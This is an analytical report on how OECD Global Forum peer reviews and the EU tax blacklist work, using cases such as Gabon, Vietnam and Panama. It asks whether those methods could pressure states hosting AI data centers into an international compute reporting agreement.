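# Tax peer reviews and blacklists, and whether they could bring data-center host states into compute reporting

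## The problem of states that stay outside

Money and computing can both move to places where a government's taxes or regulations do not apply. Since the late 1990s tax authorities have responded by reviewing one another's laws, publishing blacklists of places that fall short of agreed standards, and penalizing dealings with those places. Researchers who study AI oversight now face a similar problem with compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which they count in chips or in the arithmetic operations those chips perform. If some states agreed to report and limit AI compute, developers could rent it in states that had not. Nobody has yet tried reviews and blacklists on such states, so most of the evidence on whether these methods could work has to come from tax.

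Writers on tax speak of jurisdictions rather than countries. A jurisdiction is a state or territory with its own tax or regulatory law. Several places on today's blacklist are not independent states. Guam, for example, belongs to the United States, and Anguilla is a British overseas territory.

### A bank account and a rented cluster

Suppose a dentist in Spain keeps savings in a foreign bank, in an account owned by a company registered in a third jurisdiction. The company is a shell, with no staff or business, that exists to own the account. Spain taxes the dentist on the interest wherever it arises, and its tax authority can demand records from the dentist and from Spanish banks, but not from the foreign bank. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, explains in *Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* that getting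 information across a border requires another government's help and an international agreement to base it on. Even if the bank's government helps, it may be able to provide only the name of the shell, and Spain then has to ask the government of the place where the shell is registered. If either government refuses or never collected the information, the dentist stays hidden. Such shells were cheap and plentiful. Cota (2026), in *Panama removed from EU's tax haven 'blacklist'*, recalls that a single law firm based in Panama registered 214,000 of them.

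Tax authorities get such information in two main ways. Under exchange on request, one authority answers another's question about a named taxpayer or an identifiable group. Under the standard that the OECD (2009) was applying by then, the answering authority cannot refuse because of bank secrecy or because it has no tax of its own at stake. But the requesting authority must already suspect somebody. Under automatic exchange, tax authorities send each other account data in bulk every year without being asked, so officials in Madrid could receive data on the dentist's account before they knew it existed. By the OECD's count, members of its tax transparency body received a little over 250,000 requests in ten years, while in 2018 alone governments automatically exchanged data on 47 million accounts holding about 4.9 trillion euros. Automatic exchange still fails if the bank records the shell as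 the owner and does not check who is behind it.

Low taxes alone do not make a tax haven under the test in the OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000). The test starts with no or nominal tax on financial and other mobile services, then adds three other factors: no effective exchange of information, a lack of transparency in the law or its application, and foreign-owned companies with no real local presence. Two of the four factors concern information, which is why so much of the later work has tried to get governments to provide information rather than raise tax rates.

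Suppose a compute agreement obliges its members to report every training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above 10^26 operations, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described as the emerging threshold for closer scrutiny. A developer in a member state rents a cluster of 30,000 chips in a state that has not joined and reports nothing. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster performs 1.2 × 10^19 and passes the threshold in about 96 days. The developer's own government might notice a very large cloud bill, but the bill would not show what the chips were doing. The host government could find out, since the operator is subject to its law, but it has no duty to ask. If the developer rents through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller, which would play the role of the dentist's shell company, its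 government may not see even the bill.

A large data center is harder to hide than a shell company, which exists mainly as paperwork. The building is conspicuous and uses a lot of power. Belfield expected that by 2030 the biggest training runs could need five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. A state outside the reporting system would have trouble concealing a facility like that, but it could much more easily conceal who the customer was and what the customer ran. A government worried about unreported compute is therefore mostly in the position of a tax authority that knows where a bank is but not whose money it holds.

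Tax systems can tolerate some leakage, because an authority that misses one taxpayer in ten still collects from the other nine. A compute agreement meant to prevent a particular kind of dangerous model might fail if it misses a single cluster, so one state staying outside is a more serious problem for it than for a tax agreement.

Members that expect to lose activity to outsiders also have a reason to go easy on themselves. The OECD warned in 2000 that if its members cleaned up their tax regimes while other economies did not, the business would shift to those economies, giving them an unwarranted advantage and limiting the effect of the exercise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about AI. States may be unwilling to restrain their own development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because restraint by one side could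 leave it at a strategic disadvantage.

### The compute haven

In a paper written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, Belfield argues that states with rules for advanced AI would not tolerate another state that set itself up as an insecure "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Belfield uses the term only briefly, to support a proposal to withhold advanced chips from such states, and gives no test for deciding which states it fits.

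The OECD's four factors for identifying tax havens suggest a definition of a compute haven. Such a state would place no limits on large AI workloads, give other governments no information about them, keep the ownership and use of its data centers opaque, and serve foreign customers with little connection to the local economy. As with tax, the absence of limits should probably not be enough by itself to make a state a haven. A state might welcome data centers for the jobs and tax revenue, have no AI law, and be willing to tell other governments who its customers are. Calling that state a haven would be unfair, and it would waste pressure on a state that would share the information if asked.

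### What an agreement would need from host states

A compute agreement here means an international agreement whose members report AI compute and accept limits or duties based on it. None is in force as of December 2026. A host state is the state where a data center is located, and an outside host state is one that has not joined such an agreement.

Baker and colleagues divide the work of checking such an agreement into parts. One part covers declared uses, where inspectors need to confirm that developers produced their models in the way they claimed and that the models have the required properties. Another covers undeclared uses. An operator may cheat by running something extra in a known data center, or somebody may assemble a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of AI chips running for months, which excludes nearly all ordinary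 computing.

Other governments can do some of this without the host's help, such as finding buildings through satellite images and intelligence work. Belfield proposes a registry of advanced chips, each with its own identity number, in which makers and sellers would record every transfer. He thinks reports from only six companies would be enough to start it. The registry would help establish how many chips had gone to a country, but not how they were being used there. To ​determine their use, Baker and colleagues consider security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these are hard to arrange if the host government objects, and many of the technical devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

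At a minimum, members would therefore ask a host state to collect information from the operators on its territory and report it to them. The information would cover how many AI chips each data center holds, who rents large numbers of them, and how much compute the large jobs use. This resembles automatic exchange of tax information. A right to ask about a named customer would resemble exchange on request and have the same weakness, because someone must first suspect the customer.

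Even when compute is reported, an agreement needs an attribution rule to decide which state it counts toward. Suppose a Canadian developer rents chips in Brazil from an American cloud company that owns them. A rule based on location would count the chips toward Brazil, a rule based on ownership toward the United States, and a rule based on the customer toward Canada. If the agreement counted by location and Brazil were not a member, the chips would count toward no member's total, and the Canadian developer would have gained capacity that Canada's limit was supposed to cover. Counting by customer would prevent this, but only if someone discloses who the customer is. The American owner might do so under American law. If the owner is a local company, only the host state can compel disclosure.

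An outside host state would thus have to accept both the duty to report and the attribution rule, which counts a foreign customer's compute against the host's own allowance. It might report faithfully but dispute the rule, or endorse the rule but supply no figures.

### Reviewing, listing and penalizing

People often speak of "blacklisting" as if it were a single act. In tax it covers three steps, which different bodies carry out.

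In a peer review, assessors from other member jurisdictions check whether a jurisdiction meets a written standard, both in law and in practice. The main reviewer is the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which the OECD hosts and which, according to the OECD, now has 174 members. It gives each jurisdiction an overall rating for exchange of information on request, from Compliant down to Non-Compliant. Figures the OECD published in April 2009 show why promises need checking. Of the thirty tax havens that had committed to exchange on request but had not yet substantially implemented it, sixteen had no agreement under which to exchange anything. Panama, which had made its commitment in 2002, was one of the sixteen.

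Politicians or their delegates decide which jurisdictions to name publicly, drawing on reviews. The European Commission (2025) describes the EU list as an intergovernmental process led by the Council, where ministers of the member states meet. The list, often called the blacklist, names jurisdictions outside the EU that refused to make commitments or, in the words of the Council of the EU's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*, "failed to fulfil their commitments" in time. A monitoring list, often called the grey list, names those that have promised reforms and still have time to deliver them. The EU keeps a separate list for weak controls on money laundering. *The EU list of tax havens* (Ahairwe, Miyandazi and Bilal, 2021) points out that this list builds on the work of the Financial Action Task Force and has different criteria and consequences.

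Penalizing a jurisdiction means attaching consequences to its listing. Individual member states apply the penalties, which tax officials call defensive measures. These measures apply to dealings with the jurisdiction, so they usually fall first on a company or an investor, and the listed government loses business as a result.

The OECD separated these steps from the start. It reviewed 47 jurisdictions, asked them for information, let them comment on the facts, and in June 2000 named those that met its criteria. It said that this list was not a basis for coordinated penalties and that a later list would be used for that. *The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens* (Makhlouf, 2002) announced the later list almost two years afterward, by which time 31 jurisdictions had made commitments.

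When a state reforms after being blacklisted, the cause may be a reviewer's advice on what to fix, embarrassment, or the financial penalty. Which of these led to the reform matters for compute reporting, because a penalty works only if the states imposing it have enough business to withhold, while a review needs assessors and an agreed standard, and compute does not yet have even the standard.

### Five dates

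- June 2000: the OECD names 35 jurisdictions as tax havens, a count that the US Treasury also gave at the time.
- April 2009: the OECD sorts jurisdictions into 40 that have substantially put exchange on request into practice, 38 that have only committed to it, and four that have not committed. The four do so by June, as the OECD (2009) told journalists.
- September 2009: governments restructure the Global Forum and open its membership. At their meeting in Mexico, the OECD (2012) recalls, they agree on in-depth peer reviews in which all members take part on an equal footing.
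- December 2017: the EU adopts its first list, with 17 names and a grey list of 47, according to International Tax Review's *EU plays it safe with tax blacklist*.
- October 2026: EU finance ministers remove Panama and Vietnam. Eight names remain, which The Brussels Times' *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* (2026) gives as American Samoa, Anguilla, Guam, Palau, Russia, the Turks and Caicos Islands, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu.

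Different bodies compiled the list of 35 names and the list of eight, using different tests, so the fall in number is not a reliable measure of success. Russia and the US Virgin Islands were in the OECD's top group in April 2009, and both are on the EU list now. Four of today's eight were already among the 35 in 2000.

### What the evidence can settle

Simmons & Simmons' *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026) reports that the EU listed Vietnam in February 2026, after a Global Forum review found that it did not meet the standard for exchange of information on request, and that ministers moved it to the grey list in October, after it had carried out reforms and obtained a new review. The official record gives only this sequence, which is consistent with listing having prompted the reforms but equally consistent with the government having meant to reform anyway.

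Legal texts can show what a company trading with Vietnam stood to lose in those eight months, but not whether any company noticed. Theoretical models can be used to work out when such a government does better to give in, given assumptions about the gains from secrecy and the losses from penalties. Statistical studies compare many jurisdictions before and after listing, ideally with similar ones that were not listed. They come closest to isolating an effect, but they only cover what can be counted, such as bank deposits or share prices. Case histories can reveal motives and bargaining, including cases in which a large state was treated leniently. None of this evidence is about data centers. Judging how far it applies to them requires knowing where AI chips are now, who owns them, and whether the states that host them need anything that the members of a compute agreement could refuse.

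## The official record: how the Global Forum reviews and rates

The EU uses the Global Forum's ratings as one test in deciding which jurisdictions to list, and Vietnam's eight months on the EU list began with a poor result in a Forum review. These ratings cover the exchange of tax information on request. The Forum rated 119 jurisdictions in a first round of reviews between 2010 and 2016, then started a second round under a tougher standard. The second round continues because new members keep joining. The OECD's *Handbook for Second Round Peer Reviews and New Monitoring Processes* (2025) contains the standard, the procedure and the rating criteria. Outsiders can therefore check the rules for reaching a rating, but they can't always check how the Forum applied them.

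### What the reviewers look for

Exchange on request works only if somebody keeps the information, and the tax authority can obtain it and has a legal basis for sending it abroad. The OECD divides these conditions into ten elements.

| Group | Element | What the jurisdiction must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| The information exists | A.1 | Authorities can find out who owns companies, partnerships, trusts and foundations, including the people who ultimately control them |
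| | A.2 | These bodies keep reliable accounts, with invoices and contracts to support them |
| | A.3 | Banks keep records of accounts and transactions, including who is behind each account |
| The authority can obtain it | B.1 | The tax authority can demand information from anyone in its territory who has it, despite secrecy laws |
| | B.2 | Taxpayers' rights to notice and appeal do not unduly prevent or delay exchange |
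| It is exchanged | C.1 | Agreements with other jurisdictions are in force and allow effective exchange |
| | C.2 | Those agreements cover every partner that wants one and has a use for it |
| | C.3 | The authority keeps what it receives confidential |
| | C.4 | Exchange respects the rights of taxpayers and others, such as trade secrets and lawyers' privilege |
| | C.5 | The authority makes good requests and gives good answers, with a reply or a progress report within 90 days |

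For Spain to get an answer about the Spanish dentist whose foreign account belongs to a shell company, the bank must have recorded who was behind the shell (A.3), and the bank's government must be able to demand that record (B.1). That government must also be able to act without first alerting the dentist if a warning would spoil the investigation (B.2), and it needs an agreement in force with Spain (C.1 and C.2). Company records must be kept for at least five years, even if the company ceases to exist. Spain must show that the information is "foreseeably relevant" to its taxes. It may not make speculative requests with no connection to an open inquiry, known as fishing expeditions.

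The second round added a requirement to identify beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company or account. Under the first-round standard, a jurisdiction could get a good rating even if its records stopped at a shell company's formal owner.

### From questionnaire to published report

Two expert assessors carry out a review with one member of the Forum's permanent staff, the Secretariat. The assessors are public officials from other member jurisdictions who have experience of exchanging tax information, and at least one should know the type of legal system used in the jurisdiction under review. They serve in a personal capacity. The jurisdiction under review can object to an assessor who has a conflict of interest.

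The Secretariat sends all Forum members a questionnaire asking what information they have requested from the jurisdiction under review, how long the answers took and how good they were. Members have three weeks to reply. The jurisdiction sees their comments and then has up to six weeks to complete its own questionnaire, which includes questions about any complaints. Reviewers normally examine three years of practice. They judge the law as it stands when their draft first goes out for written comments, so a government can still improve its result by changing the law while the review is under way.

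The team then visits for two to four days. It meets the tax authority and, where relevant, regulators and private bodies such as company service providers or the bar association. The jurisdiction and the team agree on the agenda beforehand.

Assessors generally do not see the requests and answers, because these contain confidential taxpayer information. If a partner complains and the jurisdiction gives a different account, the assessors try to reconcile the two and may ask for redacted copies of the requests and answers. A jurisdiction that cannot provide them does not get a lower rating for it.

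After the visit, the Secretariat has four to six weeks to write a draft. The assessors comment on it, and then the jurisdiction has up to six weeks to respond. The draft then goes to the Peer Review and Monitoring Group (the review group), which consists of 30 Forum members. If the assessment team and the jurisdiction agree on the text and no member raises a substantial objection within four weeks, the review group approves it without discussion. Otherwise, the review group goes through the report element by element at a meeting, with the jurisdiction present. An approved report goes to the whole membership, which has three weeks to object, and the Secretariat then publishes it. Under these deadlines, adoption comes about six months after the visit.

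### Who can block or soften a finding

The Forum works by consensus, which it defines so that one jurisdiction alone cannot block a report's approval, adoption or publication. A member of the review group takes no part in the group's decision on its own report, although it can object when the report reaches the full membership. An objection at that stage sends the report to the Forum's 20-member Steering Group, which either returns it to the review group or puts it on the agenda of the next full meeting. If the membership then failed to adopt it, the Forum would publish an explanation naming the objectors. The rules do not specify how many objectors it takes to block a report, so several friendly states might be able to block one together.

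A finding is easier to soften than to block. The jurisdiction comments on the draft before the review group sees it, and members of the group can argue for a different rating at the meeting. Members are supposed to follow precedents from earlier reports, which limits favoritism but can also lead them to repeat an early lenient decision. Businesses and campaign groups may send information but have no part in the evaluation. The drafts and discussions are confidential, so a reader of the final report usually cannot tell whether a rating changed.

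The Forum can review a non-member to prevent it from gaining a competitive advantage by refusing the standard. It must first offer the jurisdiction a chance to join. If the jurisdiction refuses to cooperate, the assessors write the report from the best information available. This part of the procedure is the closest match to the problem of host states that stay outside a compute agreement. But tax assessors can draw on the experience of partners that have asked the jurisdiction for information, and a new compute agreement would have no such partners.

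### How findings become ratings

Reviewers first classify the law on each element as "In Place", "Needs Improvement" or "Not in Place". They then rate the law and practice together on the four-step scale. Element C.5 concerns only practice, so it receives only a rating.

The rating depends on whether there is a material deficiency, meaning a flaw in a key aspect of the element. Failing to require one type of company to record its owners would normally count. An element is Compliant if it has no material deficiencies and information exchange works. It is Largely Compliant if a material deficiency has a limited effect on exchange, and Partially Compliant if the effect is significant. It is Non-Compliant if the effect is fundamental, such as when a jurisdiction cannot get bank records at all. A likely effect is enough to lower the rating. In the first round, reviewers rated element B.2 Partially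 Compliant where the law required notice to taxpayers without exception, even if no request had yet gone wrong.

Reviewers may also rate a jurisdiction Largely Compliant when they have found nothing wrong but the jurisdiction has too little experience for them to judge, for example because few partners have ever sent it a request.

The overall rating follows rough OECD guidance, which also asks reviewers to consider which elements matter most. Ten Compliant elements give an overall Compliant. Two or more Largely Compliant elements generally limit the overall rating to Largely Compliant. Three or more Partially Compliant elements generally limit it to Partially Compliant, so a jurisdiction with two could still be Largely Compliant overall. A single Non-Compliant element should rule out an overall Compliant.

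For members that receive few requests, the Forum can review the law first and practice up to four years later. If a member's law lacks something crucial and its government makes no substantial progress within two years, the Forum rates it Non-Compliant without reviewing its practice.

### Gabon, 2016 and 2026

In its 2016 review, the OECD rated Gabon Largely Compliant overall but noted that the country's exchange practice was new and untested. Ten years later, the OECD (2026) announced that Gabon was Non-Compliant.

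| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership information | Partially Compliant | Partially Compliant |
| Accounting information | Compliant | Partially Compliant |
| Banking information | Compliant | Partially Compliant |
| Network of exchange agreements | Compliant | Non-Compliant |
| Overall | Largely Compliant | Non-Compliant |

The main reason was that Gabon had signed the Multilateral Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters in 2014 but had not brought it into force. The convention allows its parties to exchange tax information, and in 2026 some 140 potential partners still could not send Gabon a request under it. The Forum had overlooked the delay two years after Gabon signed, but it no longer did so after twelve years.

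The accounting and banking ratings, by contrast, fell because reviewers had no detailed information on how Gabon supervised and enforced its record-keeping rules, so they could not confirm that the rules worked. The OECD does not report that banks or companies had stopped keeping records. Some of the decline may also come from a tougher standard, since the 2016 review was part of the first round, when banks' records did not yet have to show beneficial owners.

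Three elements rated Partially Compliant would generally have limited Gabon to an overall rating of Partially Compliant or lower. Rating it Non-Compliant was a judgment about how much the missing treaty mattered. That judgment seems reasonable, because even good records are of little use to a partner with no right to request them.

Missing evidence counted against Gabon more than it counts against a jurisdiction that reviewers rate Largely Compliant because it lacks experience. This is probably because a government cannot control how many requests it receives, but it should be able to show how it supervises its own banks and companies.

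### New reviews and old recommendations

A jurisdiction that wants a better rating must ask for a new review and show that it has made significant progress. Since 2025 the Forum has called this an in-depth review. It normally includes another visit and produces new ratings, but a faster version can be used to check changes in the law. The Forum can also start an in-depth review itself if it suspects that a jurisdiction's compliance has worsened.

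Belize's rating rose from Partially Compliant in 2023 to Largely Compliant in April 2026, after it changed its laws and added staff to handle requests. Vanuatu received the same upgrade that month, from a rating given in 2019. Vanuatu was still on the EU list in October, so a better rating alone does not get a jurisdiction off the list.

Between full reviews, the Forum follows up on earlier recommendations through enhanced monitoring, which began in 2025. The OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026) describes the process. Each jurisdiction should be monitored every two years, though the first round will take three. Its partners comment on recent exchanges, the jurisdiction assesses its own progress, and the Secretariat checks both on paper. A panel of 11 experts advises on difficult cases, and the review group decides the status of each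 recommendation.

By June 2026 the Forum had finished assessing 39 jurisdictions, which had 217 recommendations between them. The OECD considered 32% of these addressed, at least provisionally, and 51% in progress. Jurisdictions had taken no steps or only preliminary ones on 13%, and the remaining 4% were no longer important enough to pursue. Nearly two-thirds of the recommendations concerned practice rather than law, which suggests that governments find it easier to pass rules than to show that people follow them.

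A jurisdiction that has made no material progress on a recommendation for more than three years must give the Forum a timetable and report every year. This applied to ten of the 39. The Forum also found that Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands had each regressed in some area, and gave each a new recommendation.

The Forum can use monitoring to lower a rating but not to raise one. It treats lowering a rating as a last resort for jurisdictions that persistently fail to make progress, and had not done it to any of the 39. It has exempted Russia from the process.

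### Reviews of automatic exchange

A different group of Forum members reviews automatic exchange, using separate criteria. Because automatic exchange involves no requests to trace, reviewers check whether the law requires banks and other financial institutions to identify and report their account holders, and whether the government enforces it. Without enforcement, a bank could omit half its accounts unnoticed, because the foreign tax authority does not know which accounts to expect.

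The results so far mostly concern jurisdictions' laws. The tax news service RegFollower, summarizing the Forum's 2025 annual report, put 97% of 118 jurisdictions in the top two legal categories, the second of which is for laws that need improvement. The Forum finished a first assessment of practice, based on documents, in 2022. In 2023 it began a deeper one, which includes how well financial institutions comply, and it planned to publish results for 99 jurisdictions by the end of 2026.

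Automatic exchange and exchange on request support each other. Forum members report that requests have increased since automatic exchange began, because tax authorities find an account in the bulk data and then request the evidence they need for a case.

### What a 91% pass rate means

Between 2016 and July 2026, the Forum fully reviewed 135 jurisdictions. The OECD (2026) reported that 91% were Compliant or Largely Compliant, 6% Partially Compliant and 3% Non-Compliant, or about 123, eight and four jurisdictions. In December 2025, 88% of 129 jurisdictions had one of the top two ratings. The upgrades of Belize and Vanuatu account for about one and a half percentage points of the increase.

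Forum officials met again in Montenegro in late October. *International tax transparency* (Brodie, 2026) describes the meeting as a working conference for the authorities that handle exchanges and mentions no new ratings. An undated notice from Orbitax, another tax news service, lists new reviews of Algeria, the Republic of the Congo, the Maldives and Uzbekistan, so the July totals may already be slightly out of date.

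Reform explains part of the high pass rate. Most of Belize's treaty partners reported that exchange had improved. Montserrat, whose practice the Forum has yet to review, repealed four older company laws and made existing companies re-register under a new one. RegFollower counts 88 jurisdictions that have amended their laws on automatic exchange. When a government changes the provision that reviewers criticized, the review probably shaped the reform, even if the motive was something else, such as fear of the EU list. Practical help may matter too. The OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 tax officials were trained in 2025.

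But jurisdictions can pass their reviews despite serious gaps. In June 2026, the first group under enhanced monitoring had 81 jurisdictions with 657 recommendations about material deficiencies, an average of about eight each. Only about 12 jurisdictions had failed their reviews, so at least 69 or so of the 81 must have passed or not yet lost an earlier pass. Belize is now rated Largely Compliant, although in many cases its partners still cannot get complete accounting information.

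Tanzania passed in July 2026 with a small treaty network and little experience exchanging information, while Gabon failed mainly because of its treaty network. Gabon's long delay over one treaty may justify the different results, but they show how much the criteria leave to judgment.

It is harder to tell whether the reviewers are lenient. They are officials of governments that face reviews themselves, which gives them some reason to be lenient, but many of those governments also want information from the jurisdictions they review, which gives them a reason to complain. Of the comments the Forum had analyzed by June 2026, 70% came from partners satisfied with the exchange, 13% raised at least one problem, and 17% concerned untested relationships. Excluding the untested relationships, about 84% of comments came from satisfied partners. This is decent evidence that exchange usually works when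 a partner requests information, but only 53 of 173 members sent any comments on the first group. Rich states were criticized too, with France and Ireland each receiving a new recommendation after partners raised problems.

The procedure also pushes the pass rate up over time. A jurisdiction with a poor rating can ask for a new review when it is ready, while one with a good rating usually keeps it unless the Forum takes an exceptional step. Gabon lost its pass because the second round required another full review, and the Forum currently plans no third round. Future pass rates will therefore be weaker evidence of good practice than today's, unless the Forum becomes more willing to downgrade.

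Some critics object to the OECD's role more than to particular ratings. *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026), from the campaign group Tax Justice Network, looks to a planned UN convention on tax cooperation to create the structures for setting future tax rules. The convention would change who writes the standard, but would not settle whether the current reviews are strict enough.

The Forum and the OECD defend the system mainly by its results. According to RegFollower, the annual report treats the high pass rate as a sign of the standard's maturity. The OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025) reports that governments exchanged data on more than 171 million accounts in 2024, holding nearly 13 trillion euros, and concludes that cooperation has "effectively put an end to bank secrecy for tax purposes". The number of accounts has grown from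 47 million in 2018, but it does not show how many accounts are missing or list only a shell as the owner.

The Forum's other main figure is 135 billion euros in additional revenue since 2009. RegFollower's summary of the annual report describes this money as recovered, but its later summary of the Forum's 2026 capacity-building report describes the same sum as revenue that members have identified, including 48 billion euros for developing countries. A tax authority may identify a debt and never collect it, so the amount recovered could be lower. Neither summary explains how governments counted the money, or whether they included taxpayers who came forward before anyone asked about them.

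Even if governments have collected all of it, the total cannot show how much came from reviews and ratings rather than from the exchange agreements themselves or tax authorities' own investigations. The same summary gives about 4 billion euros for 2024, roughly half the yearly average since 2009. The fall could mean that less money remains hidden, or that what remains is harder to find.

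## The official record: how the EU list is made

The Global Forum's rating for exchange on request is only one of seven tests for the EU list. Finance ministers approve the list, but the Code of Conduct Group, a body of national tax officials, does most of the work. EU governments created the group in 1998 to examine one another's tax measures, which it still does. Under guidance in the Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group (Business Taxation)* (2025), a member state normally has 12 to 24 months to withdraw a measure that the group finds harmful. The list covers only places outside the EU, so a member state that misses this deadline is not added to it.

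### From a letter to a listing

The group first chooses which jurisdictions to screen. It discussed a wider selection at five meetings in 2023 and added Brunei, Kuwait and New Zealand, according to the Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group (Business Taxation)* (2024). New Zealand met every criterion, but Brunei did not and had to promise a reform. The EU has no settled method for choosing jurisdictions, and ministers again called for work on suitable indicators in the Council of the EU's *Progress achieved by the Code of Conduct (Business Taxation) Group* (2026).

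European Commission staff help the group assess each jurisdiction, for example by sending questionnaires and analyzing the answers. If the group finds a fault, it asks the government to commit "at a high political level", for example in a letter from a minister, to correcting it by a set date. A government that commits normally goes on the monitoring list. One that refuses or misses the deadline can go on the EU list. Ministers revised the lists six times a year in 2018 and 2019, but since 2020 only twice a year, in February and October. A government that finishes its reform just after one revision therefore waits four to eight months for the next.

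The group's work on foreign income shows the sequence. Some jurisdictions do not tax income that their companies earn abroad. The EU accepts this exemption as a way to avoid taxing the same income twice, but objects if companies with no real activity can use it. In December 2019 the group's chair wrote to thirteen jurisdictions with such an exemption. The Commission sent nine of them a questionnaire. In May 2021 the group cleared three of the nine (the Maldives, Nauru and Singapore) and asked the other six for commitments. Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Qatar and Uruguay agreed, but Panama did not. Panama was already on the list for another reason, and in October 2021 ministers added the exemption to its entry.

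All five jurisdictions that made commitments eventually changed their rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group (Business Taxation)* (2026). The group had made the same request of all six jurisdictions at the same time, so the five reforms are some evidence that a request backed by the threat of listing works. The evidence is limited because no similar jurisdictions received the request without the threat.

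The group can extend deadlines. Brunei had until the end of 2025 to change its own exemption for foreign income. In January 2026 it asked for six more months for most of the reform and twelve for the capital gains part. The group allowed six months for the whole reform, after seeing a draft law and a timetable. Türkiye, which had until the end of 2020 to begin full automatic exchange, was still on the monitoring list in February 2026.

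### The seven criteria

The criteria fall into three groups: transparency, fair taxation, and action against profit shifting, in which multinationals move profits on paper to places where they pay less tax.

| Criterion | What a jurisdiction must do | Who mainly assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Exchange account data automatically with all EU members, under laws in the Global Forum's top two categories | Global Forum, with the group checking exchange with each EU member |
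| 1.2 | Have a rating of at least Largely Compliant for exchange on request | Global Forum |
| 1.3 | Sign and ratify the multilateral convention on tax assistance, or have an equivalent legal basis | The group, from treaty records |
| 2.1 | Have no harmful preferential tax regimes | The OECD's Forum on Harmful Tax Practices, or the group itself for foreign income exemptions |
| 2.2 | Not facilitate offshore structures that attract profits without real economic activity | The same OECD forum for companies, the group for partnerships and investment funds |
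| 3.1 | Apply the OECD's minimum standards against profit shifting | The group, which looks at membership of the OECD-led body for those standards |
| 3.2 | Make large multinationals report their results country by country, and share the reports | The same OECD-led body, with the group checking exchange with EU members |

For most of these criteria, the group relies on a finding that an OECD body has already made. This saves work and makes it harder for a government to complain that the EU invented the fault, especially if that government belongs to the body that found it. But any leniency in the original review carries over into the list. A compute agreement could copy the EU's letters and deadlines fairly easily, but it would first need reviewers whose findings it could use.

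By June 2026 no new criterion had taken effect, but the group had changed how it applied some existing ones. Since 2025 it has also followed the Global Forum's enhanced monitoring to look for jurisdictions that persistently fail to act on recommendations or that slip back. The group can therefore press a government that still has a passing rating. For criterion 3.2, it now checks every year whether jurisdictions it once exempted should remain exempt. Some had been exempt because no multinational with revenue above the 750 million euro reporting threshold had its parent company there.

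Under criterion 2.2, the group mainly monitors places with little or no corporate tax, where a company might book large profits without employing anyone. These places must require companies to have real local activity and must enforce that requirement. Barbados introduced a 9% corporate tax in 2024, and in January 2026 the group moved it from criterion 2.2 to criterion 2.1.

The largest planned change, a criterion 1.4 on beneficial owners, has stalled. In September 2025 the group found no viable way to write it, so the Commission instead surveyed which jurisdictions have registers of beneficial owners and who can consult them. In June 2026 ministers asked the group to keep trying. For now, the EU relies mainly on the Global Forum's reviews to test whether a member state such as Spain could learn who is behind a foreign shell company.

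### The ten entries of February 2026

The EU gives a reason for each listing. These are the ten reasons in the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on the revised EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2026), with the criterion each one concerns.

| Jurisdiction | Reason for listing | Promise or review pending |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | No automatic exchange (1.1) | None |
| Anguilla | Does not fully enforce its rules on real economic activity (2.2) | To obtain a new Global Forum review before 24 July 2026 |
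| Guam | No automatic exchange (1.1) | None |
| Palau | Has not signed and ratified the convention on tax assistance (1.3) | None |
| Panama | Harmful exemption for foreign income (2.1) | To obtain a new Global Forum review before 17 July 2026 |
| Russia | Harmful regime for international holding companies (2.1) | None |
| Turks and Caicos Islands | Does not fully enforce its rules on real economic activity (2.2) | None |
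| US Virgin Islands | No automatic exchange (1.1) and three harmful tax regimes (2.1) | None |
| Vanuatu | Facilitates offshore structures without real economic activity (2.2) | Waiting for a new Global Forum review |
| Vietnam | Rated below Largely Compliant for exchange on request (1.2) | To improve country-by-country reporting in time for a 2027 review |

Five of the ten were on the list at least partly because of poor transparency, and six because of their tax regimes or offshore structures. The US Virgin Islands was in both groups. Vanuatu's Global Forum rating rose in April, but it stayed on the list because of its offshore structures.

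The same revision removed Fiji, Samoa, and Trinidad and Tobago. The Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group report to the Council* (2026) gives the dates. Fiji signed the convention on 15 January 2026, and the OECD had confirmed in November that two tax regimes the EU objected to were gone. Samoa abolished its offshore business regime on 20 January. Both governments acted in the two weeks before the group settled its recommendations on 28 January, probably with the EU's calendar in mind. But Fiji had been on the list since March 2019 and Samoa since December 2017, so whatever pressure the list put on them took years to work. Trinidad and Tobago, also on the first list, came off after the Global Forum found its law on automatic exchange good enough, though still in need of improvement.

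### Vietnam's eight months on the list

On 10 November 2025 the Global Forum published a review that acknowledged Vietnam's efforts but rated it Non-Compliant for exchange on request. Under the EU's rules, a Non-Compliant rating leads automatically to listing, and ministers listed Vietnam on 17 February 2026. A jurisdiction rated Partially Compliant can instead stay on the monitoring list by promising to request a new review within 18 months.

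The two ratings are adjacent on the Forum's scale, so a government near the boundary has a strong reason to argue for the higher one while the Forum's review group is still discussing its report. Listing also does not seem to follow "automatically" for every jurisdiction. The Forum rated Gabon Non-Compliant in 2026, yet Gabon is not on the October list. Perhaps the EU does not screen Gabon, or has yet to act on the rating.

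Vietnam applied for a new review on 24 July. *Đưa Việt Nam ra khỏi danh sách các vùng tài phán* (2026), an article in the Vietnamese financial newspaper Thời báo Tài chính Việt Nam, says the purpose was to get the country off the EU list. This stated purpose is better evidence than the order of events alone because it links a specific step to the listing, although the Forum had seen some effort before the EU acted.

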